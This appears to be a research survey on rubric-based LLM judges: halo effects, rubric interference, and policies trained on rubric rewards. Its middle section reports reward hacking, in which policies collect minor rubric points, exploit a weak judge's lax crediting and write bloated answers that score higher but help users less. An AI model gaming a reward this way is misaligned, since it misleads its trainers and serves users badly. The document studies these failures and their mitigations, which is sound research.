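Halo effects are hard to measure because good answers tend to be good in several ways, as HelpSteer2's correlated ratings showed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports residual halo, roughly the correlation between scores on different criteria that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essays' quality. For 12 language models marking essays, it averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. But on two other sets of essays, no language model had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. According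 to the paper, these figures depend heavily on the marking scheme and the statistical model, so they can't be compared across studies.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two language models with experts and crowdworkers who rated summaries on four criteria. The models distinguished the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, and far more sharply than the crowdworkers did.

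A judge's verdict on one rubric item can also depend on which other items are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared marking a whole rubric at once with marking each item in a separate call. On HealthBench, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict on 88.7 percent of items, but its full set of verdicts matched for only 36 percent of answers. The second figure is lower because every verdict on an answer had to match. If ten verdicts each had an independent 88.7 percent chance of matching, all ten would match only 30 percent of the time. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since repeating the same prompt gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time.

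The simplest remedy is to score each item in a separate call, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does as its main method to avoid halo effects. This is slow because it takes many more calls. Rubrics in the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 items, so scoring 16 answers to a question would take 120 calls, compared with 16 if each call marked a whole rubric.

Alternatively, a developer can train the judge to give the same marks when it scores a whole rubric at once as when it scores each item separately. In the interference experiments, this training raised the share of HealthBench answers on which every mark matched from 22 to 34 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model, while a 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 36 percent. On a set of science questions, the larger model improved from 25 to 42 percent. These gains are in consistency and don't show that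 the marks became more accurate.

Marking each item separately takes more time and can also give worse results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the version that gave one score for the whole rubric did better than the version that marked each item. An overall impression can distort the verdict on one item, but it can also keep an answer that misses the main point from earning a high reward through many minor ones.

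### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Policies do learn to collect those minor points. In early runs, the chatbots that Viswanathan and colleagues trained sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The team then added one requirement to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly and without excess. SALMON's researchers had responded to similar habits in much the same way.

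Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's progress was real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of rubric items the training judge had newly credited that three leading models all rejected.

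| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The judge mostly made simple mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a rubric item, counting points the answer hadn't made, or accepting something on roughly the same topic. That judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so hacking may account for some of the gains reported there.

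A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with answers from the original model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of requests when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9 percent rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. This makes sense, because a rubric can list the facts an answer needs but not every error or unnecessary detail it might contain.

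*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes worse answers after rubric training to adding up points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics was tested on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

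Shortening the answers by 42 percent left the physicians' score unchanged, so length was not the main cause. The researchers then divided each rubric into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. Suppose the acidosis rubric has one group for treatment (the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the risk) and another for the calculation. Answer A completes neither group, so its reward drops from 0.68 to 0. Answer B completes the treatment group and keeps its reward of 0.49, so it ranks first.

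Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers argue that the untrained model scored well because its answers were cautious, even though they failed most of the detailed requirements.

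The damage also depended on the subject. Two judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but on writing tasks they preferred the trained model almost every time. The medical result would be more convincing if clinicians had read the answers, because a language model applied the physicians' criteria.

Another remedy, tested in *Rubric Dropout*, is to leave out random criteria at each training step, with the same ones left out for every answer to a request. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored test answers every 20 steps. Over the last third of training, the scores Claude gave averaged 50.4 percent when all criteria were used and 57.4 percent when about half were dropped. In medicine, the gain was only 2 points.

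However, the best scores during training were closer, at 67.5 and 69.8 percent in science. Dropping items mainly slowed the later decline, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have given most of the benefit.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that moment without paying for stronger judges. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models scored the policy highest. It can show when training with a weak judge has stopped helping, but it can't detect a requirement missing from the rubric.

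Missing requirements have to be added to the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method for revising criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the requirements the original rubric was meant to express.

### Reusing one grader for different objectives

There is less evidence about how developers use such graders in their products. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programs matter in large-scale training. This doesn't show that either company switches objectives by editing a rubric. NVIDIA gives more detail about changing principles between rounds for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but the grader it used had already been trained to follow principles.

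*AdaPRA*, a research example, uses a general model to review agents' work against rubrics. Its starting rubrics came from one model's attempts at relatively easy contests, but they also helped in 54 harder contests and when a DeepSeek model did the work. AdaPRA did not use the reviews to train a policy, so the agents had far less opportunity to learn the grader's weaknesses.
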